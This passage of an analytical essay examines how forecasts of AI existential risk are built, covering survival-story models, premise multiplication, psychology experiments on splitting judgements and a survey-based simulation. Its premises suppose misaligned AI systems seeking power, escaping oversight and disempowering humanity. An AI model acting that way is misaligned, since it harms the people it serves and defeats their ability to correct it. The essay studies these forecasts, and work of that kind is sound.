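*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, builds its whole estimate from four ways humanity could survive. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans it. In alignment, powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. In oversight, people reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so. Doom requires all four to fail. It includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

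They describe several imaginary estimators, who judge each way to survive on the assumption that the ones above it have failed:

| Chance that it saves humanity | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
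| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of doom | 0.01% | 6.3% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist's probability for each way to survive is nine times the pessimist's, which makes the optimist's probability of doom 1/6,561 of the pessimist's. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable because every way to survive faces a serious obstacle. AI is attracting a great deal of money and talent, a ban would have to hold worldwide, AI systems may compete with people for resources, and small failures of oversight add up over the few thousand years that the estimate covers.

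The paper concludes that the probability of doom is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance can stay below 5% only by giving alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75%. The paper calls this quite a strong attitude, but it's milder than it sounds. A person who gives alignment 50%, and oversight 50% if alignment fails, has already reached 75%. Giving each of the four only slightly more than 50%, assuming the earlier ones fail, is enough to bring the probability of doom below 5%.

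Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no view either way should give doom a higher probability than this model first suggests, because of how the layers of protection relate to each other. For example, the probability would be higher if all four layers had the same unknown chance of failing. If every value from 0% to 100% seems equally likely, the technical plateau has a 50% chance of failing. As with the hard and easy worlds, each failure makes the next one more likely, so the chances for the other three layers rise to 67%, 75% and 80%. The probability of doom is then 20%, about three times the moderate optimist's figure.

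The estimate could also be too high, because humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) points to worlds with many superhuman AI systems, where well-behaved ones might restrain the others. Dung suggests using the survival stories for an upper bound and more direct methods for a lower bound.

In a published reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are willing to add a fifth story, but they doubt missing stories raise their estimate much. They compare themselves to a host who lists the reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend stays away, the reason will probably be on the list. But the host has seen many people skip parties, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI, so there is less reason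 to think the list of survival stories is nearly complete.

Dung's two bounds would also have to be about the same event, but Carlsmith's 5% covers AI systems that seek power by 2070, while the survival stories cover thousands of years and include terrorists who use AI.

Svarc's *Defending Alignment* keeps the same division but disputes the case against alignment. Svarc argues that nobody would conclude that nation-states will destroy humanity just because they have conflicting goals and seek power. We would also want an explanation of how they would do it, and Svarc wants the same for AI. If this persuaded the alignment fan to raise the probability of alignment from 50% to 80%, the probability of doom would fall from 21.6% to 8.6%.

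### Long lists of ways to survive or fail

A list of ways to survive can produce the same error as the multiple-stage fallacy, because doom requires every one of them to fail. If experts give each way a 50% chance of working, four ways leave a 6.3% chance of doom and eight leave 0.4%. If the eight came from splitting the original four more finely, the risk hasn't changed, and the experts should have given each of the eight a lower chance.

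Listing ways to fail has the opposite effect. If someone lists five independent routes to catastrophe and gives each 5%, the chance that at least one happens is 23%. If they divide each route into four and still give each item 5%, the chance rises to 64%. People seldom publish such calculations, but someone who has heard twenty stories about how AI might kill everyone could make the same mistake without arithmetic, by feeling that one of them is bound to come true.

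Shapira, the debate host, uses a list of eleven claims that contradict the case for doom, and argues that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one. After debating him in 2025, a blogger set aside one claim as a repeat and another as mostly irrelevant, put probabilities on the other nine, and calculated a 31% chance of doom by 2040. Some of those nine also overlap. The blogger gave 30% to the claim that intelligence makes an AI system morally good and 40% to the claim that AI is aligned by default, but if the first is true, so is the second. Counting both in full makes doom look less likely.

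The blogger's final answer, however, was 2.76%. The blogger reached it by multiplying 31% by three factors that didn't come from the eleven claims. These were 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters aren't worried, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials don't seem to be either. A commenter pointed out that these factors limit the answer to 9% whatever the claims imply. The limit results from a mathematical mistake. The blogger called the numbers Bayes factors, which measure how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another, but Bayes factors multiply odds rather than probabilities. Applying them to the odds would have given 3.8% and set no upper limit.

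### Mixed models and trees

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, combine requirements and alternative routes in one formula. It has four factors:

- p1 is the probability that transformative AI, which does all economically valuable work better than people, arrives within the chosen period.
- p2 is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions.
- p3 is the probability that its goals are misaligned when it does.
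- p4 is the probability that, if its goals are good at first, it can't correct them when they later go wrong.

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

In Growiec and Prettner's model, doom requires both arrival and takeover. After a takeover, it can result from goals that are bad from the start or from good goals that later go wrong. Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover. They acknowledge that this leaves out accidents and misuse, so the total risk should be higher.

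They found no expert estimates of the four factors, although Carlsmith's reviewers had judged similar premises. They therefore chose their own numbers to reproduce overall estimates given by well-known people, and they warn readers not to attribute the numbers to those people. Many combinations give the same total, so a match is no evidence that the numbers are right. For example, 50% for every factor gives 19%, while 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% give 20%. The first set implies an even chance that transformative AI won't arrive in time, whereas under the second it is certain to arrive in time and has a 70% chance of speeding up economic growth without taking over.

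Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes an online tree that a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp built in 2026. Each branching point divides possible worlds into those where a statement is true and those where it's false. Users say how likely each kind of world is and how likely the catastrophe is in it, and the website calculates the weighted average:

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe | A) + P(not A) × P(catastrophe | not A)

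The tree branches four times, on whether AI makes the catastrophe more likely, whether most of the danger comes from a single AI system, whether that system has an internal model of the danger, and whether it expects the danger to happen. Building the tree led the team to consider powerful, well-meaning AI systems that cause a catastrophe by mistake. Until then, they had assumed that a dangerous AI system would want the catastrophe.

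Some readers thought Herrington's tree divided the possibilities in unhelpful places. One considered it irrelevant whether the AI system has a model of the catastrophe, and wanted questions about how fast AI will improve, whether present alignment methods will keep working and whether governments will act. The tree can cover every possible world without helping users make the hardest judgement, because they still have to give an overall estimate at the end of each branch.

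Giving 50% to every question shows how much each division contributes by itself:

| Division | Probability of doom if every answer is 50% |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | 1.6% |
| The four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues | 6.3% |
| Carlsmith's three premises | 12.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner's four factors | 18.8% |
| Herrington's tree | 50% |
| Soares's three requirements for survival | 87.5% |

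The highest result is 56 times the lowest, although the answers are identical. If an expert knows little about a question and answers near 50%, their overall result will move closer to the number in the table. Adding branches to Herrington's tree doesn't change its 50%, because the tree averages over cases instead of multiplying the probabilities of requirements. But that doesn't make 50% a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing about the catastrophe.

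### What a fair division needs

A division favours neither side only if its cases don't overlap and together cover every possibility. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers every future in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. It sorts these futures into five pathways by who intended to kill: a state, another institution, an individual, an AI system or nobody. The pathways could still overlap if, say, a state and an AI system both intended to kill, and they don't cover futures in which people survive but have no power.

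When nobody can divide the possibilities so neatly, the list needs an "other" category. In 2021, 75 of the 135 researchers in AI safety and governance who were sent a survey replied. It asked them to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and to divide 100% probability among five well-known scenarios and "other scenarios". The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other". Most of the other scenarios that respondents described had never been described publicly.

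Individual answers varied widely despite the similar medians, which suggests that researchers had strong views and weren't just spreading their probability evenly. Every scenario got at least 70% from at least one respondent, and 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. The organisers acknowledged that the scenarios weren't fully separate. Their definition of the catastrophe was also very broad, and technically included a nuclear war that well-aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time.

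The survey's percentages are shares of each person's risk, because it didn't ask how likely the catastrophe was. If someone's overall estimate was 10% and they gave "other" a 20% share, 2 percentage points came from scenarios outside the list. Asking for the probability of each of the five listed scenarios and adding them up would have given 8%. A list of ways to survive also needs an "other" option. Cappelen and colleagues mention "other survival stories" but leave the calculation to the reader. If the moderate optimist gave a 20% chance to some unlisted way of surviving after the other four had failed, the probability of doom would fall from 6.3% to 5%.

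## Experiments on splitting a judgement into parts

People tend to find a possibility more probable once somebody has named it, so their estimates can depend on which possibilities a list names and which it leaves to "other". Psychologists have studied this tendency and related ones since the 1970s, mostly with questions about illnesses, gambles, broken-down cars and everyday facts. Some experiments measure how much an answer changes when the experimenter divides the question. Others use questions with known answers to find out whether dividing them makes people more accurate, since an answer can change a lot without getting closer to the truth.

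### Judging several events together

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Participants overestimated the chance that every event in the series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. Bar-Hillel found that the judged probability of a compound event stays too close to the probability of its parts.

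For example, suppose 90% of the balls in an urn are red and 10% are white, and someone draws a ball seven times, putting it back each time. The chance that all seven are red is 48%, but a person who starts from 90% and adjusts too little might guess 70%. The chance of at least one white ball is 52%, but a person who starts from 10% might guess 30%. If people make the same mistake about AI, their overall estimates will be too high when catastrophe requires several likely steps, and too low when it could happen in many unlikely ways.

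Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people break the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone, an error they call the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known problem, Linda is 31, studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the longer description, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The longer description resembles Linda more because she sounds like a feminist and doesn't sound like a bank teller.

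The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In a new group, 57% still rated the longer description as more likely. When they asked another group which description to bet on for a $10 prize, 56% chose the longer one. Training in statistics helped more. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake.

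People who knew the subject made this mistake too. The same researchers gave 103 physicians short case histories and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked a typical and an untypical symptom together as more probable than the untypical symptom alone. Nearly all of those asked said they had understood that the patient could have other symptoms too.

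The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. Tversky and Kahneman asked some participants how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. They asked the others how likely it was that both this suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen that year. The geometric means of the answers were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events, even though both events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone.

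Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people judging the chance that a cause and its effect both happen find it easier to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause happened. That second probability is usually higher, and it raises their answer. Someone estimating the chance that AI systems take control and then destroy humanity might similarly give an answer too close to the chance that the systems would destroy humanity if they took control.

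The Istanbul result doesn't show that overall estimates of AI risk are too high, because either group of forecasters could have been wrong. Mentioning the invasion may have made the suspension sound too likely, or the forecasters who heard only about the suspension may have failed to think of anything that would cause it. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both mistakes. A survey question about extinction from "future AI advances" doesn't specify how AI would cause it, so it resembles the question about suspending diplomatic relations alone. The result is a better reason to distrust detailed stories of AI takeover, because adding a plausible detail can make a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable.

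Simple changes to a question can prevent many of these mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. The second number can't be larger than the first, but 65% of the students gave a larger one. When the researchers first asked a new group for the percentage of men over 55, only 31% made the mistake. The error rate was 25% when they asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages, and 11% when they made both changes.

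Thinking about each part before judging the whole was enough to make most of these students' answers consistent, even though none of them multiplied anything. An interviewer could use the same method for AI risk by asking an expert how many of a hundred possible futures contain each stage of the argument, and how many contain all of them. Clearer wording may explain part of the improvement, because "probable" can also mean "plausible", while a number of men out of a hundred has only one meaning.

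### Naming the possibilities

Tversky later worked with Derek Koehler on a theory of how descriptions affect probabilities. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. The theory gives each description an amount of support, written s, which stands for how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

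P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually judge an event more probable when its description spells out the cases it covers, which is called the unpacking effect. For example, they give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" than to death from "a natural cause", although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

Suppose an expert's support for "AI causes a catastrophe" is 2 and their support for "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe" is 8. Their probability of catastrophe is then 2/10, or 20%. If an interviewer names several routes to catastrophe and the support for catastrophe doubles to 4, the probability rises to 4/12, or 33%. If the interviewer instead names several ways to avoid one and the support for no catastrophe doubles to 16, the probability falls to 2/18, or 11%. The expert has learned no new facts about AI in either case.

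Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack and divided his possible futures into four: dying in hospital, leaving hospital but dying within a year, living for one to ten years, and living for more than ten years. Each of 52 physicians in Tel Aviv judged the probability of one of the four. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. The true probabilities must add up to 100%, so the physicians as a group overestimated the probability of whichever future they were asked to judge.

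The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues asked half of 149 medical students how likely the man was to survive his hospital stay, and the other half how likely he was to die during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So people overrate a named possibility when it competes with several unnamed ones, not simply because they were asked about it.

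This is mildly reassuring for questions with two possible answers, such as whether an AI catastrophe will happen or whether one of Carlsmith's premises is true. The probabilities experts give for the two answers should add up to about 100%. But consistent probabilities can still be wrong, and either would change if the interviewer listed specific ways one of the answers could come true. Adding up separate estimates for many kinds of AI catastrophe is riskier, because naming each kind raises the probability people give it.

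Naming a possibility can also lower the probability that people give to the others. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about the same young woman with abdominal pain, telling them that she had only one condition. Half of the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other illnesses. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, while the three added illnesses and "none of the above" got 69% in total on the long one. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one.

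The effect also appears in other settings. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced staff of large accounting firms judged a possibility to be more than twice as likely when the experimenter divided it into four parts. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) found that listing the parts of a trip raised people's estimates of its carbon emissions.

The effect appears even when the question gives no hint about the answer. People asked about appendicitis may assume that the interviewer had a reason to mention it. Tversky and Koehler removed this kind of hint by having people take the last digit of their phone number, which is unrelated to family size, and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

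Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied the reverse of unpacking, leaving possibilities out, in a 1978 paper reprinted in 2012 as *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways in which something can fail. Theirs covered the reasons a car might not start, with seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". They showed it to experienced mechanics and asked how many of 100 breakdowns belonged to each branch. Another group of mechanics saw a tree with three branches missing. This group should have assigned all the breakdowns from the missing branches to "all other problems", but they assigned too few.

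*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible reasons for this. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. These reasons suggest, in turn, reminding people of other causes, labelling the branches better, and warning people that the list is incomplete. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased than people who knew less, but they still moved too little probability to the last category.

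These results weaken the argument by Cappelen and colleagues that survival stories missing from their list would barely change their estimate of doom. People who read a list usually underestimate what is missing from it, and even the mechanics did so about cars. Likewise, someone who has just worked through Carlsmith's six premises will probably give too low a probability to catastrophes that happen in other ways, so the figure they add for those cases deserves little trust.

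### The pull towards equal shares

People's answers also lean towards equal probabilities for whatever categories the analyst has chosen, as Fox and Clemen show in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start with equal probabilities, an "ignorance prior", and then adjust too little for what they know.

The categories can depend on how a question is worded. If someone asks how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week, it's natural to think of two cases, hotter or not, and start from one half. If they ask how likely the hottest day is to be Sunday, it's natural to think of seven days and start from one seventh. Fox and Rottenstreich found in 2003 that wordings like these led people towards different answers. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of their study, also found the effect,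 though it depended on context more than expected.

A tendency to give each category an equal share may explain part of the Stanford doctors' estimates. Equal shares would be 33% on the short list, which had three categories, and 17% on the long one, which had six. The doctors' averages for gastroenteritis were close to these, at 31% and 16%. But they gave ectopic pregnancy about 19% on the short list, well below an equal share, so they were also using their medical knowledge.

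The pull towards equal probabilities might also explain why AI researchers gave a higher mean probability when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment than they gave to "extremely bad", one of five categories in another question. The direct question has two possible answers, so the pull is towards 50%, while with five categories it is towards 20%. Both means were below these values, and the direct question's mean was higher, as Fox and Clemen's account predicts. The survey wasn't designed to test this, and the questions also differed in content.

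In a claim-by-claim estimate, each premise is either true or false, so each answer is pulled towards 50%. This gives some experimental support to Soares's worry that Carlsmith's format would produce low totals even for people with no firm opinions. An overall estimate isn't neutral either, because a yes-or-no question about catastrophe also pulls answers towards 50%.

### Does splitting make people more accurate?

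Splitting a judgement into parts has worked most clearly for estimates of quantities. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* (Burns and Pearl, 1980) describes a 1975 experiment in which Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon asked almanac-style questions, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States processed in 1972. Some participants answered directly, while others received instructions for breaking the question into smaller ones. Splitting helped, especially on questions about which people knew almost nothing.

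Splitting the estimate helps here because the parts are more familiar than the whole. Someone with no idea how much tobacco is smoked in total could still make reasonable guesses about the number of adults, the share who smoke, how much they smoke and how much tobacco a cigarette contains. With AI risk, the parts aren't obviously more familiar. An expert may know a good deal about how fast AI is improving, but the chance that power-seeking systems would go on to disempower nearly everyone is hardly more familiar than the chance of catastrophe itself.

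Splitting has a weaker record with probabilities. Burns and Pearl also describe two experiments from 1973 in which Gettys and colleagues had people combine several pieces of evidence by intuition, and compared their answers with ones calculated from the data they had seen. In the experiment about students' heights, scores, sexes and subjects of study, the intuitive answers were almost as accurate as the calculated ones. The calculated answers were clearly more accurate only in the other experiment, which used a version of an urn problem. The calculations also had the advantage of using real data, whereas someone who splits a question about AI has to guess every number.

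Burns and Pearl removed that advantage in their own experiment. They had 107 engineering undergraduates answer 24 yes-or-no questions about themselves, arranged in pairs such as whether their mother had blue eyes and whether they did. Then 58 graduate students estimated the results, for pay that depended on their accuracy. For each pair, half of them estimated how many undergraduates had a blue-eyed mother, how many of those had blue eyes, and how many of the rest did. The other half went in the opposite direction, starting with the undergraduates' own eyes. Anyone with one set of three numbers can calculate the other set:

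P(mother | student) = P(student | mother) × P(mother) / P(student)

Here "mother" means that the mother has blue eyes, and "student" that the undergraduate does. Burns and Pearl made 48 comparisons between a direct guess and a calculated figure for the same conditional probability, checking both against the undergraduates' answers. Only nine showed a clear difference, with the calculated figure closer in five and the direct guess closer in four. They concluded that splitting a judgement into parts does not always improve it.

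This is good evidence that calculation doesn't automatically improve a probability, at least on everyday subjects. It's weaker evidence about long arguments, because the graduate students' estimates covered only two linked facts at a time. The study also measured accuracy by squared error, which scores an answer of 1% almost as well as 0.1% when the truth is 0.1%. That tenfold difference may be all that experts disagree about when they estimate extinction risk.

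Whether multiplying separate answers helps depends partly on how their errors are related. Suppose an expert's answer for each of six premises is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.2. If the errors are unrelated, some cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2^√6, or about 1.6. If all six answers are wrong in the same direction, because the expert is an optimist or a pessimist, the factor is 1.2^6, or about 3. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, it is about 2.3. Multiplying is an improvement only if a direct estimate is typically wrong by a larger factor than the product.

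Many direct estimates of AI risk are worse than that, judging by how widely people disagree. But for some premises, an error of a factor of 1.2 is too optimistic. Carlsmith's reviewers gave answers between 0.1% and 95% for alignment difficulty, so most of them must have been wrong by much more, and errors on the other premises would not cancel out mistakes that large.

### Tests on real forecasts

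The Good Judgment Project collected real forecasts from 2011 to 2015. Kokotajlo, who later reviewed Carlsmith's report, summarised the project's results in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019). The organisers gave randomly selected volunteers about an hour of training in probability, common biases and ways of approaching a question. The trained volunteers were more accurate in all four years. Philip Tetlock, who ran the project with Barbara Mellers, advises forecasters to break seemingly intractable problems into smaller ones.

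The experiment can't show how much splitting contributed, because the training taught it together with other methods. The trained volunteers also made more forecasts per question than the others, so some of the gain may come from extra effort. Of the recommended methods they recorded using, only comparison classes (looking up how often similar events have happened) were associated with significantly better forecasts. The other methods may still be useful, since forecasters may have saved them for harder questions, but these records don't specifically support splitting.

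The questions were also easier than those about AI risk. Most concerned events less than a year ahead, and the organisers chose ones for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, so forecasters rarely had to distinguish a chance of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand. Extinction from AI also has no close comparison class, which makes the method with the best record hard to use.

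Kokotajlo is more critical of forecasting by storytelling, in which someone imagines a detailed future, adjusts it until it seems plausible and judges its probability by how plausible it feels. He calls this unpromising by itself, which fits the Istanbul experiment. But Tetlock sees a use for competing stories. A forecaster who finds an AI takeover story compelling could write an equally detailed one in which the same systems arrive and people stay in control.

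### Which mistake does multiplying correct?

Multiplying a person's probabilities for each event brings the estimate closer to the truth if people overrate the combination when they judge it as a whole. It takes the estimate further from the truth if people underestimate how likely each event is once the earlier ones have happened.

In a review of earlier studies, Tversky and Kahneman report that people generally give A and B together a higher probability than the product of their own answers for B and for A given B. Most of the mismatches among Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters went the same way, with the overall probability higher than the product of the separate answers. Psychologists would have predicted this for almost any subject, so we learn little about AI from it.

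The gap also doesn't show which number is wrong. Suppose someone gives 60% to B, 50% to A given B, and 40% to both. The product is 30%. The 40% may be ten points too high, or the 50% may be too low, since 67% would make the answers consistent. Tversky and Kahneman describe the gap as an overestimate of the combination. Bar-Hillel's gambles support that reading, because people overestimated the probability of a series of events even though anyone could calculate it. But the chances of the separate events in a simple gamble are fixed, so people have little opportunity to misjudge them. Such an experiment can detect overestimates of the combination, which multiplying corrects, but not errors in judging the separate events, which multiplying compounds.

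Experiments suggest that people's conditional probabilities can be too high or too low. Tversky and Kahneman cite their earlier finding that a strong causal link biases these estimates. In the health survey, for instance, students who thought about age and heart attacks together gave too much weight to the connection. An expert with a vivid idea of how misaligned systems would seek power might therefore give the later stages of an argument too high a probability. Burns and Pearl, however, found that in 65% of cases the true proportion was closer to 0% or 100% than the average estimate was. Such estimates are too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones.

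None of these experiments tested the failure that Yudkowsky blames, in which people imagine that several earlier stages have happened but adjust their estimates of later stages too little. A test would require a chain of five or six linked events with known frequencies, and participants who judged each event assuming the earlier ones had happened.

Even so, a pull towards 50% can affect the two methods very differently. Imagine an expert whose every answer is a mixture, with 80% of the weight on the probability they would otherwise give and 20% on 50%. The table shows what they would say about an outcome that needs six equally likely stages:

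| Probability without the pull | Direct answer | Product of six answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 26% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 74% | 69% | 40% |

The 20% weight is made up, but it illustrates how each method's error depends on the true risk. If the catastrophe is very unlikely, the direct answer is far too high and the product is about right. If it is likely, the direct answer is nearly right and the product is much too low. At 20%, the two are off by similar amounts in opposite directions. A sceptic can therefore have a sound reason to prefer the product, and a pessimist to prefer the direct answer, but neither can show that their method is better without assuming how likely the catastrophe is.

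### From puzzles to AI experts

Many of these experiments used students, and Tversky and Kahneman say that they designed their problems to produce mistakes. The 85% error rate on the Linda problem therefore doesn't measure how often people make the same mistake in ordinary work. The results also may not apply equally to AI researchers, because their task is different.

The experts have one advantage, because someone who reads six premises in order can see that all six together are less probable than the first three, just as the statistics students could see how Linda's two descriptions were related. Careful people can still make mistakes, and Carlsmith's three-premise version gave a slightly lower probability than his six-premise one. But that discrepancy is much smaller than those in the experiments, and he had the two versions side by side.

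Survey respondents have no such help. Like the forecasters in Istanbul, they see one wording and never find out how they would have answered another. That makes the Istanbul experiment a fairly close model for surveys of overall estimates. Its participants were professionals, the events were political and had no obvious base rate, and the answers were below 1%. The discrepancy was a factor of more than three. Knowledge of the subject is unlikely to remove such an effect, given how physicians and auditors performed in their own fields.

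The experiments are a poorer guide to the probability an expert reaches after weeks of work on an argument. Their participants mostly judged two or three events at a time, within minutes. Carlsmith and his reviewers had time to look for missing routes and to compare their answers. They also had stronger opinions about the conclusion than participants had about Linda, and the experiments don't measure how such opinions affect probability estimates.

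Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail and to spell out the alternatives to the diagnosis they have in mind. An interviewer asking about AI could likewise list several ways a catastrophe could happen and several ways people could prevent one, described at about the same length. For the expert whose support was 2 for catastrophe and 8 for survival, doubling both would leave the answer at 20%. Nobody knows beforehand whether two lists will have equal effects, so it would be safer to show different lists to different experts and see how much their answers change.

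## Averaging over uncertain premises and disagreeing experts

An expert who knows that wording can shift an answer may prefer to give a range of probabilities for each premise, as Carlsmith did when he tried low and high values. If the expert also states how likely the values in each range are, an analyst can calculate how likely each possible product of the premise probabilities is.

Suppose a catastrophe requires six premises. An expert thinks that each has a probability of either 20% or 80%, and finds the two values equally likely. Suppose also that the premises are independent, so that learning the right value for one gives no clue about the others. There are then 64 equally likely combinations. The table imagines a hundred worlds for each:

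| Premises at 80% | Worlds | Chance of catastrophe in each | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.006% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 600 | 0.03% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.4% | 8.2 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 1.6% | 24.6 |
| 5 | 600 | 6.6% | 39.3 |
| 6 | 100 | 26% | 26.2 |

The catastrophe happens in about 100 of the 6,400 worlds, so its probability is 1.6%, the mean of the products. The median is only 0.4%, and anyone who used it as the probability would expect 26 catastrophes instead of 100. The median doesn't depend on how dangerous the worst worlds are. Worlds with at least five premises at 80% make up 11% of the total but account for about two thirds of the catastrophes.

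The expert could have calculated the 1.6% without using ranges. The average of 20% and 80% is 50%, and multiplying six probabilities of 50% gives 1.6%. When premises are independent, replacing each number with a range that has the same mean leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged.

The ranges do show how widely the products spread. Each premise is four times as likely at 80% as at 20%, so the highest product is 4^6, or 4,096, times the lowest. High and low values partly cancel, but the spread still grows with every premise. A single premise is either double or half its middle value of 40%, while the product of six typically differs from its middle value by a factor of 2^√6, or about 5.5. The mean product is higher than the median because multiplying by a given factor adds more percentage points than dividing by it removes. Quadrupling 0.4% adds 1.2 points, while dividing it by four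 removes only 0.3.

If the premises' probabilities are all high or all low together, the product is either 26% or 0.006%. The mean is then 13%, eight times as high as before, even though each premise still averages 50%. The same thing happened in the hard and easy worlds, where one hidden fact determined the chances at every stage.

### Mixing the answers of 42 people

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, applied ranges to AI risk in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay's headline figure is a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, which matches the example above only by coincidence. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists the essay among the third-prize winners but adds that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

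Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but assumed that AGI would be invented and set no deadline. To exclude misuse, Bates also asked how likely it was that nobody would deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
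|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
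| Direct estimate | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The simulation then worked as follows:

1. Pick one respondent's answer to the first premise at random.
2. Do the same for each of the other premises, so that the six answers usually come from different people.
3. Multiply the six answers.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and examine the spread of the products.

About half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. He urged funders to plan separately for low-risk and high-risk worlds and to pay for research into which one we are in. By this analysis, the most useful premise to study is whether AI could go on to disempower nearly everyone.

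Bates explains the low products by pointing out that a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and an answer of 100% for the last premise keeps the product at 1.3%. This explains well why a typical product is low, but the probability of catastrophe also depends on the simulations that happened to contain no low answers, and their products can be very high.

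The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, converted back into a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The ordinary mean of the simulated products was about 9.6%, six times as high.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when many estimates suggest there should be plenty. If a coin toss had decided whether the universe contained ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, yet nobody should be surprised to see none. That reasoning works because the average is a number of civilisations, while the question is how likely it is that there are none. In the AI simulation, each product is already a probability, so their average answers the question. If a coin toss decided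 whether the risk was 3% or 33%, the risk before the toss would be 18%.

Bates presents the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. Most of it actually comes from changes in how the answers are averaged, as other calculations from the same survey show:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each premise by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the ordinary mean | 17.3% |
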